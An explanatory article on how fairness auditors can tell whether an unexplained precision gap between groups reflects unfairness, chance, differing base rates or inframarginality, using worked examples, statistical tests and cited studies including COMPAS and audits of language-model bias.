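# Unexplained precision gaps between groups: how auditors can tell unfairness from other causes

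## What has an audit shown when it finds a precision gap but no cause?

A fairness audit examines how a decision system treats different groups of people. The system may be a statistical model, a set of rules, a team of officials or some mixture. It picks people out for a decision, such as which benefit claimants to investigate, who gets a loan or which students an adviser will phone. One common check is to take everyone the system picked and compare the share of correct decisions in each group. That share is the system's precision, and a difference in precision between two groups is a precision gap.

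Sometimes auditors find a precision gap, check each part of the system, and find no bias in any part. These findings don't establish whether the system is unfair.

### The measures, and an example

A flag here means a positive decision, and the label is the recorded answer that auditors judge decisions against. In a fraud system, the label might be an investigator's finding. In lending, it might be whether the borrower repaid. Each person falls into one of four cells, depending on whether they were flagged and whether their label is positive.

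| | Label: true | Label: false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | TP (correct flags) | FP (wrong flags) | TP + FP |
| Not flagged | FN (missed cases) | TN (rightly left alone) | FN + TN |
| Total | TP + FN | FP + TN | N |

Four measures come straight out of these counts:

- Precision is TP / (TP + FP), the share of flags that turn out to be correct. It also goes by the names positive predictive value and hit rate.
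- The flag rate is (TP + FP) / N, the share of a group that the system flags.
- The base rate is (TP + FN) / N, the share of a group for whom the thing predicted is true, flagged or not.
- The false positive rate is FP / (FP + TN): of the people for whom the thing is not true, the share the system flags anyway.

People often confuse precision and the false positive rate. Both depend on the number of wrong flags, but they have different denominators. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) illustrates the difference with prisons. The proportion of people in jail who are innocent corresponds to 1 minus precision (the false discovery rate), while the proportion of innocent people who are in jail corresponds to the false positive rate. A country with one tiny prison full of innocent people does terribly on the first measure and very well on the second. The two measures can also rank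 groups in opposite orders. In Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by investigative journalists, flags on Dutch applicants were wrong more often than flags on non-Dutch applicants (39.6% against 33.3%), but the false positive rate was lower for Dutch applicants (25.9% against 43.9%).

Now suppose a system covers 5,000 people in two groups.

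| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged | 400 | 100 |
| Flags confirmed | 280 | 60 |
| Flags not confirmed | 120 | 40 |
| Flag rate | 10% | 10% |
| Precision | 70% | 60% |

The precision gap is 10 percentage points. The auditors examined each part of the system that they could study or remove separately, such as an input feature, a sub-model, a rule or a human review step. They found none biased.

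These counts include outcomes only for flagged people, as is often the case in practice, because agencies seldom investigate people they did not flag. The counts therefore give only minimums for the base rates and false positive rates. The base rate is at least 7% in group A (280 of 4,000) and 6% in group B (60 of 1,000), and both could be much higher if the system misses many cases. The false positive rate is at least about 3.2% in group A and 4.3% in group B.

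Most systems of this kind give each person a score and flag everyone above a threshold, which was 0.56 in Amsterdam. Scores are calibrated when they match actual frequencies, so that about 70% of the people who score 0.7 turn out to have a true label. Auditors check this within each group. According to *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, applying a single threshold generally gives groups unequal precision, even when the scores are perfectly calibrated in every group.

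### Whom a wrong flag hurts

When a flag is a burden, it harms the person flagged. Investigators in Amsterdam could ask for a flagged applicant's bank statements, summon the applicant to meetings and visit their home. If flags in the example lead to investigations like these, 40 of every 100 flagged people in group B are investigated needlessly, compared with 30 of every 100 in group A. *Aequitas* (2018), a paper on an early audit toolkit, therefore advises auditors to compare groups on wrong flags when a system is punitive and on missed cases when it offers help.

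In lending, by contrast, the flag is an approval and a wrong flag is a loan that goes bad, so the lender loses first. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, assumes for illustration that a bad loan costs six times what a good one earns. At that ratio, a lender needs about 86% of approved loans to go well to break even, and would lose money on both groups in the example. A borrower who defaults is left with a debt and a damaged credit record. Wrong flags can also harm others in the group. The chapter gives the hypothetical example of a company that hires from two groups at the same rate, but chooses carefully from one and carelessly from the other. The people it chose carelessly do worse, and their whole group acquires a "negative track record".

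When a flag offers scarce support, part of the harm from a wrong flag falls on someone who was not flagged. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of a system that identifies students at risk of failing, notes that a wrong flag uses up an advising slot that a struggling student needed and may stigmatise the flagged student. *Case Study* (2020), on social services meant to prevent repeat misdemeanours, treats a wrong flag as little more than wasted effort. That programme also had few places, so a wrong flag left someone else out, but *Case Study* counts that harm under missed cases.

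So the same 60% for group B can raise opposite concerns. The system may be flagging group B on weaker evidence if a flag leads to an investigation, or approving group B by a lower standard if it leads to a loan. An auditor also has to state which decision counts as positive, because usage varies. In *Fairness Theatre*, the positive prediction is that a student will succeed, so a student wrongly marked as at risk is a false negative.

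### Three claims in one sentence

An auditor in the example might report that the system is biased against group B, because only 60% of its flags on that group are right. That sentence combines three claims: that precision is lower for group B in general, not only among these 500 flags; that something specific about the system causes the difference; and that the difference wrongs the people in group B. An auditor could have excellent evidence for any one of these claims and none for the others.

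Whether the gap exists beyond the sample is a statistical question. The answer depends on how many flags the auditors observed, how those cases entered the data, and how much the figures could change with other cases. Group B has only 100 flags, and ten more confirmations would have closed the gap. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that auditors who report a difference without allowing for sampling error raise false alarms in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones. An auditor can test whether the gap exists beyond the sample without knowing how the system reaches its decisions, but needs to test each comparison separately. In data from COMPAS, a score that estimates whether US defendants will reoffend, *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) could certify higher precision for African-American defendants than for Caucasian defendants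 overall, but not for every subgroup. When it could not certify a gap in one direction, that result did not test for a gap in the other direction.

A larger sample does not reveal why a precision gap exists. Suk (2026), in *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research*, separates finding out whether a disparity exists from understanding why, and argues that measures of association cannot uncover the mechanism "even with unlimited data". In the example, the system might apply a lower threshold to group B, so that weaker cases are flagged and 60 of 100 flags are correct. Or 70 of the 100 might be correct, with investigators wrongly closing ten of them. The auditors would have the same table in both cases, and a million flags would give them the same percentages. To tell the two apart, they need to re-examine closed cases, run a trial with a changed threshold, or use a causal model whose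 assumptions they are prepared to defend.

Even a full causal account of a gap doesn't settle whether it is unfair, because someone still has to decide which causes are acceptable. Suk gives the example of a test question that one group answers correctly less often than another. The effect of group on answers is permissible where it runs through the ability the test is meant to measure, but not where people of equal ability answer differently because of their group. Data on answers can't supply the judgments needed to tell these cases apart. Suk notes that these are substantive and normative judgments about what the test measures and what people will use it for.

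In the employment case *Essop and others v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court treated proving a disadvantage, explaining it and justifying it as separate questions. The Home Office required staff to pass a Core Skills Assessment before promotion to certain grades. A 2010 report established that ethnic-minority candidates and older candidates had lower pass rates, but nobody could work out why. The Home Office argued that the staff who sued had to prove the reason, and the judges unanimously rejected that argument. They held that statistics can establish the disadvantage, and that claimants must show that the requirement caused it but need not explain how. The employer may still justify the requirement. The judges sent the claims back to an employment tribunal without deciding whether the assessment was discriminatory.

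The court heard a second appeal alongside it, in which the reason for the gap was known. The Prison Service paid its chaplains partly by length of service, and Muslim chaplains had shorter service on average because the service had not put them on salaries before 2002. That claim failed because the tribunal had found the disadvantage justified while the service moved to a shorter pay scale. The claim about the unexplained gap could still go forward. These cases concerned pass rates and pay rather than precision, and fairness covers more than the law, but the rulings strongly suggest that explaining a gap is a separate task from justifying it.

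Calling a gap "unexplained" means only that its cause is unknown. The Commission on Race and Ethnic Disparities' *The Report* (2021), from an inquiry set up by the UK government, treats unexplained racial disparities as a category separate from institutional, systemic and structural racism, and defines them as persistent differences with no conclusive evidence about the causes. A gap can leave that category because someone learns more about its cause, even if the system has not changed. The Commission has another category for disparities explained by factors such as geography, class or sex, but knowing that class produces a gap does not settle whether an institution should allow it.

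### Two opposite errors

An audit that finds a precision gap but no cause has not ruled out unfairness. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested an audit procedure on synthetic patient data in which they had planted disparities. One step diagnoses whether a disparity comes from the labels or from the model's use of proxy features (inputs that stand in for group membership). It classified all 144 controlled cases correctly. But when they set it to check the wrong columns, it recovered none of the 48 cases in which the model was the source, and it gave no warning. They note that a clean result can mean at least three things, all of which produce the same output: the disparity is absent, the check looked at the wrong features, or the group was too small for the test to detect anything. Synthetic data can show that this failure is possible, but not how often it happens in real audits.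 The choice of what to examine matters in real audits too. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) reports no significant gender disparity at Barcelona's employment agency when comparing only who registered with who got hired, but five disparities when following the whole process.

The opposite error is to treat a gap as proof of unfairness. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, describe this as common practice and give a mathematical reason against it. They examine the best possible predictor, which returns the true probability of the outcome given the available information, under six causal structures in which groups differ in some way. Optimal prediction doesn't guarantee equal performance across groups in any of the six. A gap can therefore appear in a system that nobody could make more accurate,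 and a difference in base rates is enough to produce one. Their argument assumes that the data are representative and that fairness in the setting requires accurate prediction for every group. An auditor would have to defend both assumptions. They also conclude that equal performance is an unreliable sign that a system is fair.

Testing specialists have argued over this for decades. The 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the field's shared rulebook, say that group differences in outcomes should trigger "heightened scrutiny" for bias but do not by themselves show that a test is biased or unfair. That seems the right rule for precision gaps too. *Misconceptions about Group Differences in Average Test Scores* (2019), from the National Council on Measurement in Education, a professional association, quoted the rule when critics asked the University of California to stop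 using admissions tests. But it then asserted that unequal educational opportunity causes the score differences, and compared criticism of the tests to blaming a thermometer for global warming. The claim about opportunity is also causal, and the score differences support it no better than they support the critics' claim. The same *Standards*, in a passage that Suk quotes, say more cautiously that in most cases the explanation may be "some combination of real differences and bias".

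The gap between 70% and 60% has several possible explanations, and more than one can be true. The gap may be due to chance, or the two groups may have different base rates. There may be a hidden confounder, an unmeasured factor that differs between the groups and also affects whether flags are correct. The cause may lie outside the system, such as in the labels or in the records that other agencies supply. Or a component may be biased, alone or in combination with another, in a way that the auditors' checks could not detect.

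## Could the gap be due to chance?

Chance can produce a precision gap in two ways. The auditors saw only a sample of the cases the system will decide, and precision in that sample may happen to be unusually high for one group. The system may also be partly random, so that retraining it or giving it the same case twice changes the result. The first problem, sampling error, is easier to handle because an auditor can estimate it from the counts alone.

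### How well do 500 flags measure the gap?

The standard error of a gap is the typical size of its sampling error. For a difference between two proportions, it is

SE = √( pA(1 − pA)/nA + pB(1 − pB)/nB )

where p is a group's precision and n is its number of flags. In the example, group A contributes 0.7 × 0.3 / 400 = 0.000525 and group B contributes 0.6 × 0.4 / 100 = 0.0024. The square root of their sum is 0.054, or 5.4 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed gap, so it runs from about −0.6 to 20.6 points. Intervals built this way contain the true gap in about 95% of samples.

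The counts are therefore compatible with no gap, and also with a gap of 20 points. Gaps near the observed 10 points fit the data much better than gaps near either of those extremes, and an auditor who started with no view either way would now put the probability that group A has the higher precision at about 97%. The p-value, which is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large in either direction if the groups really had equal precision, is about 0.06. That narrowly misses the conventional 5% threshold, but the miss should make very little difference to the auditor's conclusion.

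Group B's 100 flags account for 82% of the variance. Checking another 100 flags in group B would narrow the interval to between 1.9 and 18.1 points if its precision stayed the same. Checking an unlimited number of extra flags in group A would narrow it only to between 0.4 and 19.6 points.

An agency might object that the 500 flags are all the flags its system has made, so there is no sample and no sampling error. For a claim about the past this is right: 40 of the 100 flags on group B did turn out wrong. But auditors usually want to say how the system treats the two groups in general, including people it has yet to assess, and for that purpose the 500 flags are still a sample. (The interval also assumes that they are a sample of the right population, which is a separate problem.)

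The formula above works badly when counts are small or precision is close to 0% or 100%. If 9 of 10 flags are correct, it gives an interval of 71% to 109%. If all 10 are correct, it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. The Wilson interval avoids both faults by including the true values that would make the observed count unsurprising. It gives 60% to 98% for 9 of 10, and 72% to 100% for 10 of 10. For a gap between two groups, Newcombe's method combines the two Wilson intervals, and the Agresti–Caffo method adds one correct and one wrong flag to each group before applying the ordinary formula. The choice of method matters a good deal for a subgroup with 15 flags, but hardly at all in the running example, where Newcombe's method gives a similar interval of −0.2 to 20.7 points.

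### How many flags would be enough?

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a gap of a given size when the gap is really there. Suppose the true precisions are 70% and 60%. To have 80% power at the 5% level, the auditors need this many flags in each group:

n = [ 1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB)) ]² / (pA − pB)²

Here p̄ is the average of the two precisions, 65%. The numerator is about 3.56 and the denominator is 0.01, so each group needs about 356 flags. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of flags needed.

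| True precision in A and B | Gap | Flags needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | 20 points | 93 |
| 70% and 60% | 10 points | 356 |
| 70% and 65% | 5 points | about 1,380 |
| 70% and 68% | 2 points | about 8,400 |

With 400 flags in group A and 100 in group B, the audit's power, or chance of detecting a true 10-point gap, was a little under 50%. The smallest gap it could detect with 80% power is about 2.8 standard errors, or 15 points. To reach 80% power for a 10-point gap, the auditors would need about 320 flags in group B, with group A still at 400.

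### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal

An audit can therefore miss a gap because its sample is too small. A non-significant result means the data don't rule out equal precision, but in the example they don't rule out a 20-point gap either.

To show that two groups have nearly equal precision, an auditor needs an equivalence test, which tries to reject the hypothesis that the gap is large enough to matter. The auditor first chooses a margin, the largest gap that would be too small to matter, and then usually runs two one-sided tests, one at each end of the margin. Both tests succeed if the whole 90% interval for the gap lies inside the margin, so the auditor can just check the interval. In the example, the interval is 1.1 to 18.9 points, so the auditors could claim equivalence only with a margin of 19 points or more, which nobody would accept. If both groups really had a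 precision of 70%, the auditors would need about 1,440 flags in each group for an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence within 5 points.

The choice of margin is a judgment about how large a difference matters, and the auditor should make it before seeing the results. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, for example, Young and Matthews (2026) gave language models medical cases that differed only in the patient's race and sex, and asked for a pain rating from 0 to 10 and a decision about opioids. For the ratings, they set a margin of one point, half the change that clinicians regard as important, and every difference fell within it. They acknowledge that this margin was generous, since the clinical figure comes from changes within individual patients with chronic pain. They therefore also tried a quarter of a point, and 237 of 238 comparisons on one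 set of cases still passed. For the opioid decisions in the first of their two studies, they could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points, so they report that they detected no difference but do not claim that none exists.

That paper also includes a test that could not have found a significant result, however biased the models were. The test used six cases the researchers had written themselves and treated the case as the unit of analysis, which left only 64 possible arrangements. The smallest possible p-value was therefore 2/64, or 0.031, which could not remain significant after correction for seven comparisons. Young and Matthews acknowledge this and base their conclusions on 50 other cases.

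Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, treat the burden of proof as a moral choice. Their "optimist" presumes a model fair until the data show otherwise, and their "pessimist" presumes it unfair. Both ask whether every group gets at least some minimum level of performance, rather than whether performance is equal. If the measure is precision, the optimist could call the system in the running example fair if the required minimum were 68% or lower, the top of group B's 90% interval. The pessimist would call it fair only if the minimum were 52% or lower, the bottom of that interval. For a minimum between those figures, the data support neither verdict. Himmelreich and colleagues point out that the optimist's rule could reward an organisation for not collecting data on small groups, although this did not happen in their experiments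 on benchmark datasets, where the optimist's figure generally rose as they added data. The pessimist's rule seems better when wrong flags do serious harm, but an auditor who uses it will often fail a system because there is too little data on small groups.

### Many groups, many chances of a false alarm

So far there has been one comparison, but auditors usually make several, by sex, age, nationality and so on. If ten independent comparisons each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Combining attributes makes the problem much worse. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 subgroups from three attributes with two values each, one with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. Testing all of them at the 5% level would produce about 130 false alarms even if the system were even-handed. Rechecking the same gap over time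 also adds to the number of comparisons.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. If the gap between A and B were one of ten comparisons, its corrected interval would run from about −5 to 25 points. This correction keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it makes real gaps much harder to detect. A less strict remedy, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among the alarms raised. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times 5% divided by the number of comparisons, and counts that result and all those before it as significant. Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons in their second study. If there had been no real differences, about 69 would have passed the 5% threshold by chance. None was significant under the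 Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

Both corrections start from separate tests, but real groups overlap. Young women, for example, count both as women and as young people. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) handles this overlap with the bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing data. For precision, the data are the flagged people and their labels, and the method works as follows.

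1. Compute each group's disparity, which is its precision minus a target, such as the precision of a comparison group.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size from the same cases, with replacement, so that some cases appear several times and others drop out. Recompute the target and every group's disparity.
3. For each group, subtract the original disparity from the new one. Multiply the result by the group's share of the original cases and by its share of the new ones, so that wild swings in tiny groups do not swamp everything else. Record only the largest value across all the groups.
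4. Repeat this several hundred times, and find the value t that 95% of the recorded maxima do not exceed.
5. For each group, subtract t divided by the square of the group's share from the disparity found in step 1. The result is a lower bound on the group's true disparity.

Because t covers the largest error in any group, all the lower bounds hold together in about 95% of large samples. Overlapping groups have correlated errors, so the method subtracts less than it would if the groups were unrelated. In this simple form, it subtracts too much for small groups, since halving a group's share quadruples the amount subtracted. Cherian and Candès therefore add a scaling factor so that, for all but the smallest groups, the bound tightens with the square root of the group's size, as an ordinary confidence interval does.

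Cherian and Candès distinguish two uses of such bounds. An auditor can certify a group by showing that the system performs adequately for it, or flag a group (as opposed to a person) by showing that its disparity exceeds some tolerance. The two uses need different safeguards because a false certificate presents a harmful system as safe, while a mistaken flag mostly leads to further checks. For certificates, Cherian and Candès limit the chance that any are false. For flags, they compute a bootstrap p-value for each group and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, so that on average no more than, say, 10% of the flagged groups are flagged by mistake. Many groups will be neither certified nor flagged, including group B in the example if the tolerance is 5 points.

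Cherian and Candès applied this to the COMPAS reoffending score. Among 2,525 Black and white defendants rated high-risk, they certified with 90% confidence that precision was at least 1.87 points higher for Black defendants. When they looked for groups whose precision was at least 5 points below average, they flagged women, women under 25 and white women under 25, groups that an audit by race alone would have missed.

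These guarantees hold only in large samples. In one simulation, Cherian and Candès allowed a 10% chance of any false certificate, and the actual rate was 14.5% with 100 cases, 17% with 400 and 9.5% with 1,600. An auditor with a few hundred flags should treat the stated confidence as too high.

Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, offer an alternative that needs no resampling. They give every case a weight and calculate how uneven the weights must be for the reweighted data to have exactly the gap being tested. If a zero gap requires very uneven weights, it fits the data poorly. They use the chi-squared distribution to convert the unevenness into a p-value. In simulations with 2,000 cases and two groups, their 95% confidence regions contained the true values 94.75% of the time, compared with 90% for the bootstrap. A simplified version of their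 method took a few seconds, compared with 50 minutes for the bootstrap. The comparison used the version of the bootstrap without the scaling factor.

Tang and colleagues issue a "certificate of fairness" whenever their test fails to reject a zero gap, a mistake that equivalence tests are designed to prevent. Under that rule, the system in the running example would be certified by a 95% test, and the easiest way to earn a certificate would be to audit very few cases. Their interval for the COMPAS precision gap, 1.8 to 5.8 points, also looks too narrow. With the 2,174 defendants they report and precision near 60%, the margin would be about 4 points on either side even if the two groups were equal in size, but theirs is 2. They seem to have left out the sampling error in the comparison group's precision, which Cherian and Candès include by recomputing the target in step 2. In the running example,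 treating group A's 70% as exact would narrow the interval from [−0.6, 20.6] to [0.4, 19.6], turning an inconclusive gap into a significant one.

### Searching for the worst group

The corrections above assume that the auditor listed the groups in advance. An auditor who searches the data for the group with the lowest precision will tend to pick one whose measured precision is below its true precision by chance. Suppose a system has a true precision of 70% for everyone, and the auditor divides the flags into 20 subgroups of 25. The worst subgroup will show a precision of about 53% on average, but in fresh data the same subgroup would return to about 70%.

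Cherian and Candès recommend splitting the data for this reason. The auditor searches one part freely, for instance with a regression tree, which divides people into groups with different error rates. The auditor then uses the other part to test only the groups the search found. An even split halves the sample available for testing, which makes the intervals about 40% wider. If the auditor can define the whole family of possible groups beforehand, no split is needed, because the simultaneous bounds already cover every group in it.

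A similar problem affects single-number measures of disparity, such as the absolute gap between two groups or the distance between the best and worst of several. These measures can't be negative, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel. Suppose groups A and B both had a true precision of 70%, and each audit covered 400 flags from A and 100 from B. Over many audits, the signed gap would average zero, but the absolute gap would average about 4 points. With six groups of 100 flags each, all at 70%, the highest and lowest would differ by nearly 12 points on average.

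Himmelreich and colleagues quote Lum, Zhang and Bower, who showed in 2022 that common measures of disparity don't account for chance variation, "exaggerating the extent of performance disparities". The bias is largest when groups are small or numerous, so an organisation that compares summary scores across systems may rank them partly by sample size. An auditor can easily remove part of the bias by subtracting the average sampling variance from the variance between the groups' observed precisions, because the observed variance is, on average, the sum of the true variance and the average sampling variance. With six groups of 100 flags each and precisions of about 70%, the sampling variance is 21 (in squared points). If the observed variance is 30, the estimate of the true variance is 9, and the groups typically differ from their average by about 3 points, rather than the 5.5 calculated from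 the raw figures.

### Chance in the system

All these methods treat the system's decisions as fixed. But training a machine-learning model involves random choices, so a second model trained the same way may flag different people. Two studies from 2023 measured how much this affects fairness results.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, split each of several standard datasets into training and test data in ten ways. For each split, they trained 101 models on resampled training data and measured how often two of the models agreed about the same person. With one type of model on the COMPAS data, about half of the people had an agreement rate below 70%. For nearly a quarter it was about 50%, so the decision depended on little more than which model was used. Cooper and colleagues then combined the models' predictions by vote and withheld a decision wherever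 the models disagreed too much. In almost every task, the groups' error rates came out close to equal without any attempt to equalize them. They conclude that many published findings of unfairness on these datasets reflect chance variation in a few training runs. They also note that other researchers later found a similar effect in combinations of deep neural networks.

That conclusion needs qualification because Cooper and colleagues compared false positive and false negative rates but did not test precision. Their figures for the voting models also leave out the people on whom the models disagreed, who tend to be the hard cases. In one dataset, the error rate was close to 40% among the people left out and 8% among the rest. A public agency usually has to decide about everyone, so it can't remove a gap by leaving those people out.

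In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023), Ganesh, Chang and colleagues looked for the source of the variation by training 50 small neural networks in each of three settings. When they varied both the starting weights and the order of the training data, the fairness score (based on differences in error rates between men and women) varied widely. Varying only the order produced about as much variation, and varying only the starting weights produced far less. The most recent training examples had the strongest influence, so the score could swing between one pass through the data and the next. An auditor can therefore measure the instability by comparing snapshots from a single training run, which takes less computation than training 50 models. The same swings mean that a developer could stop training when the score looks good.

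Whether run-to-run variation matters depends on what the audit claims. If the claim is about the one model that an agency uses, only sampling error matters, because that model's decisions affect people regardless of what another training run would have produced. If the claim is about the method of building the model, or about whether the next version will have the same gap, both sources of error count. Suppose retraining typically moves the gap by 3 points. The combined standard error in the example is then √(5.4² + 3²), or 6.2 points, and the interval widens to about −2 to 22.

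Chance is a more direct problem with language models, because the same model can answer the same question differently. Recent audits therefore measure a noise floor, which is how much the answers vary when the case stays the same. Young and Matthews compared pairs of answers to identical prompts with pairs in which only the patient's identity differed. In earlier work they cite, a clinical model changed its decision in 8.7% of repeated queries, and in 17.9% of those about controlled drugs. Without a noise floor, an auditor who saw 10% of decisions change with the patient's race could easily mistake this instability for bias. In Young and Matthews's own audit, the choice of model and settings affected the answers far more than the patient's identity did. The same reference patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on that choice.

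The gap between groups and the noise floor have to be measured in the same way. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) tested models on hiring, lending and medical triage, using names to suggest six combinations of race and gender. In an early draft, they compared the spread of scores across the six groups with the difference between two identical runs, got a ratio of about 2.4, and interpreted it as a substantial disparity. They later proved that the ratio would average about 2.25 with no disparity, because the range of six random draws is wider than the difference between two. Building the noise floor from six repeated runs, or from a simulation of them, corrects this error.

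A gap below the noise floor can still be real. The floor measures how much single decisions vary, and averaging over many decisions can reveal a much smaller but steady shift. In four of Morla and colleagues' hiring tests, the spread between groups was no wider than noise would produce, yet a test that shuffled the group labels showed a consistent difference, with names suggesting white men scoring lowest. The shift was 0.16 to 0.31 times the typical variation between repeated calls. Auditors therefore need both the floor and a direct test for a consistent difference.

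These audits changed a name or a label and checked whether the answer changed, so they didn't need to know which answers were right. Precision is harder to re-measure by running the system again, because the second run may flag people nobody has investigated, and there is no record of whether those flags are correct. An auditor can still rerun the system on the same cases and count how many of the original flags recur in each group.

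### When one group gets more of the randomness

Random variation does not excuse a gap if the variation falls mainly on one group. Cooper and colleagues argue that decisions that are systematically more arbitrary for some groups can amount to discrimination. If retraining would reverse half of the flags on group B but few of those on group A, people in group B are getting worse treatment, even if precision is the same for both groups.

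This is a good objection, but it is separate from the complaint about unequal precision and needs its own evidence. The auditor has to measure agreement between runs within each group, which requires no labels. The findings so far are mixed. Cooper and colleagues rarely saw a clear difference between groups, and in the clearest case, a dataset on income, decisions about men were less consistent. Ganesh and colleagues found that predictions for high-earning women, the smallest category in their income data, were almost twice as likely to change during training as those for any other category.

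Instability can also cause a real precision gap. A model trained on few people from group B may make unstable decisions about them, and Cooper and colleagues found that unstable decisions are wrong much more often than stable ones. An auditor who examined more flags would then confirm the gap, and retraining the model might reverse many of the individual decisions while leaving group B's precision just as low.

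## Can one standard applied to everyone still give unequal precision?

Even if the gap persists after the auditors check more flags, the system may still be treating the groups the same way. Groups can differ in ways that produce unequal precision under a single standard. The simplest such difference is in base rates.

### How the base rate affects precision

Precision depends on three quantities: the base rate (b), the false positive rate (FPR) and the true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of people with a true label whom the system flags. In a group of N people, bN have a true label, and the system correctly flags TPR × bN of them. It wrongly flags FPR × (1 − b)N of the rest. Dividing the correct flags by all flags cancels N and gives

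precision = (TPR × b) / (TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b))

Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each. In both, the system flags 80% of the people with a true label and 10% of the others.

| | Base rate 30% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People with a true label | 300 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 240 | 160 |
| Wrong flags | 70 | 80 |
| Flag rate | 31% | 24% |
| Precision | 77% | 67% |

Precision differs by almost 11 points even though the error rates are identical. When the predicted outcome is rare, precision falls nearly in proportion to the base rate. With the same error rates, precision would be about 14% at a base rate of 2% and 7.5% at a base rate of 1%.

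It is tempting to conclude that the system is even-handed and the base rates are to blame. But equal error rates are not the same as an equal standard. Suppose a given piece of evidence is equally informative in both groups, and the system flags everyone whose evidence is strong enough. If the weakest case it flags in the first group has a 50% chance of being correct, a case with the same evidence in the second group has only a 37% chance, because the odds started at 1 to 4 rather than 3 to 7. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) makes the general point that equalising false positive rates requires different thresholds of risk for different groups. So a difference in base rates can fully account for a gap while the system still flags one group on weaker grounds. (The recorded base rates may also be wrong, for instance if investigators look harder at one group.)

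### What the impossibility results mean for an auditor

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, rearranged the same formula:

FPR = b/(1 − b) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR

If two groups have equal precision but different base rates, their true and false positive rates cannot both be equal. To raise the second group's precision to 77% while still catching 80% of true cases, the system above would have to cut that group's false positive rate from 10% to about 6%. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. The score had roughly equal precision for both groups at the usual cut-offs, so its error rates had to differ. ProPublica had reported those unequal error rates as evidence of bias.

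Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related theorem about the scores themselves in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. It involves three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, people with a positive label have the same average score in both groups, and so do people with a negative label. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. They can hold approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

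If base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, an auditor who checks enough measures will find a gap in at least one, so finding a gap is weak evidence of a defect. The auditor should choose the measure in advance, based on who a wrong decision would harm, and explain the choice.

Neither theorem makes a precision gap inevitable, as COMPAS shows, but a developer can create one by pursuing another kind of fairness, equal error rates. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) worked out when calibrated scores can give equal error rates at a chosen threshold. This is a weaker requirement than Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions, which concern average scores rather than a single threshold. If base rates differ, Chouldechova's formula implies that any such system that wrongly flags some people must have unequal precision. An auditor who finds a precision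 gap should therefore ask whether someone adjusted the system to equalise its error rates.

### The outcome test and its flaw

The inference from unequal precision to unequal standards is older than machine learning. In 1957 the economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test as an alternative to the benchmark test, which compares how often each group gets a positive decision. The benchmark test can mislead because if a bank approves Black applicants less often than white ones, the applicants may differ in ways that the bank could see and the analyst could not. Becker's test compares the results of the decisions. If Black borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the bank has apparently been lending only to exceptionally creditworthy Black applicants. The direction reverses for police searches. If searches of one group turn up contraband less often, officers seem to be searching that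 group on weaker evidence. An auditor who infers from the 60% precision in group B that the system is biased against that group is applying Becker's test.

One standard can give unequal precision because precision is an average over everyone who qualifies, whereas the standard is reflected only in those who just qualify. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) illustrate this in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*. Suppose every white driver has either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, every Black driver has either a 1% or a 50% chance, and officers can tell which. They search anyone whose chance is at least 10%. Searches of white drivers then succeed 75% of the time and searches of Black drivers 50% of the time. The outcome test would indicate discrimination against Black drivers, although the officers applied one rule to everyone. This problem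 is known as inframarginality.

The gap can also appear between less artificial groups. Gaebler and Goel (2025), in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, draw smooth, overlapping distributions of two groups' probabilities of repaying a loan. A bank lends to everyone who is at least 50% likely to repay. Among borrowers, 71% repay in one group and 64% in the other, because the first group has more applicants well above the threshold.

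The running example could have arisen in the same way. Suppose the system flags everyone with at least a 50% chance of a true label, and its flags are a mixture of strong and weak cases:

| | Flags in group A | Flags in group B | Share correct in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong cases | 240 | 20 | 80% |
| Weak cases | 160 | 80 | 55% |
| All flags | 400 | 100 | |

Group A then has 280 correct flags out of 400, and group B has 60 out of 100. These are the figures the auditors found, and they come from accurate scores and one threshold.

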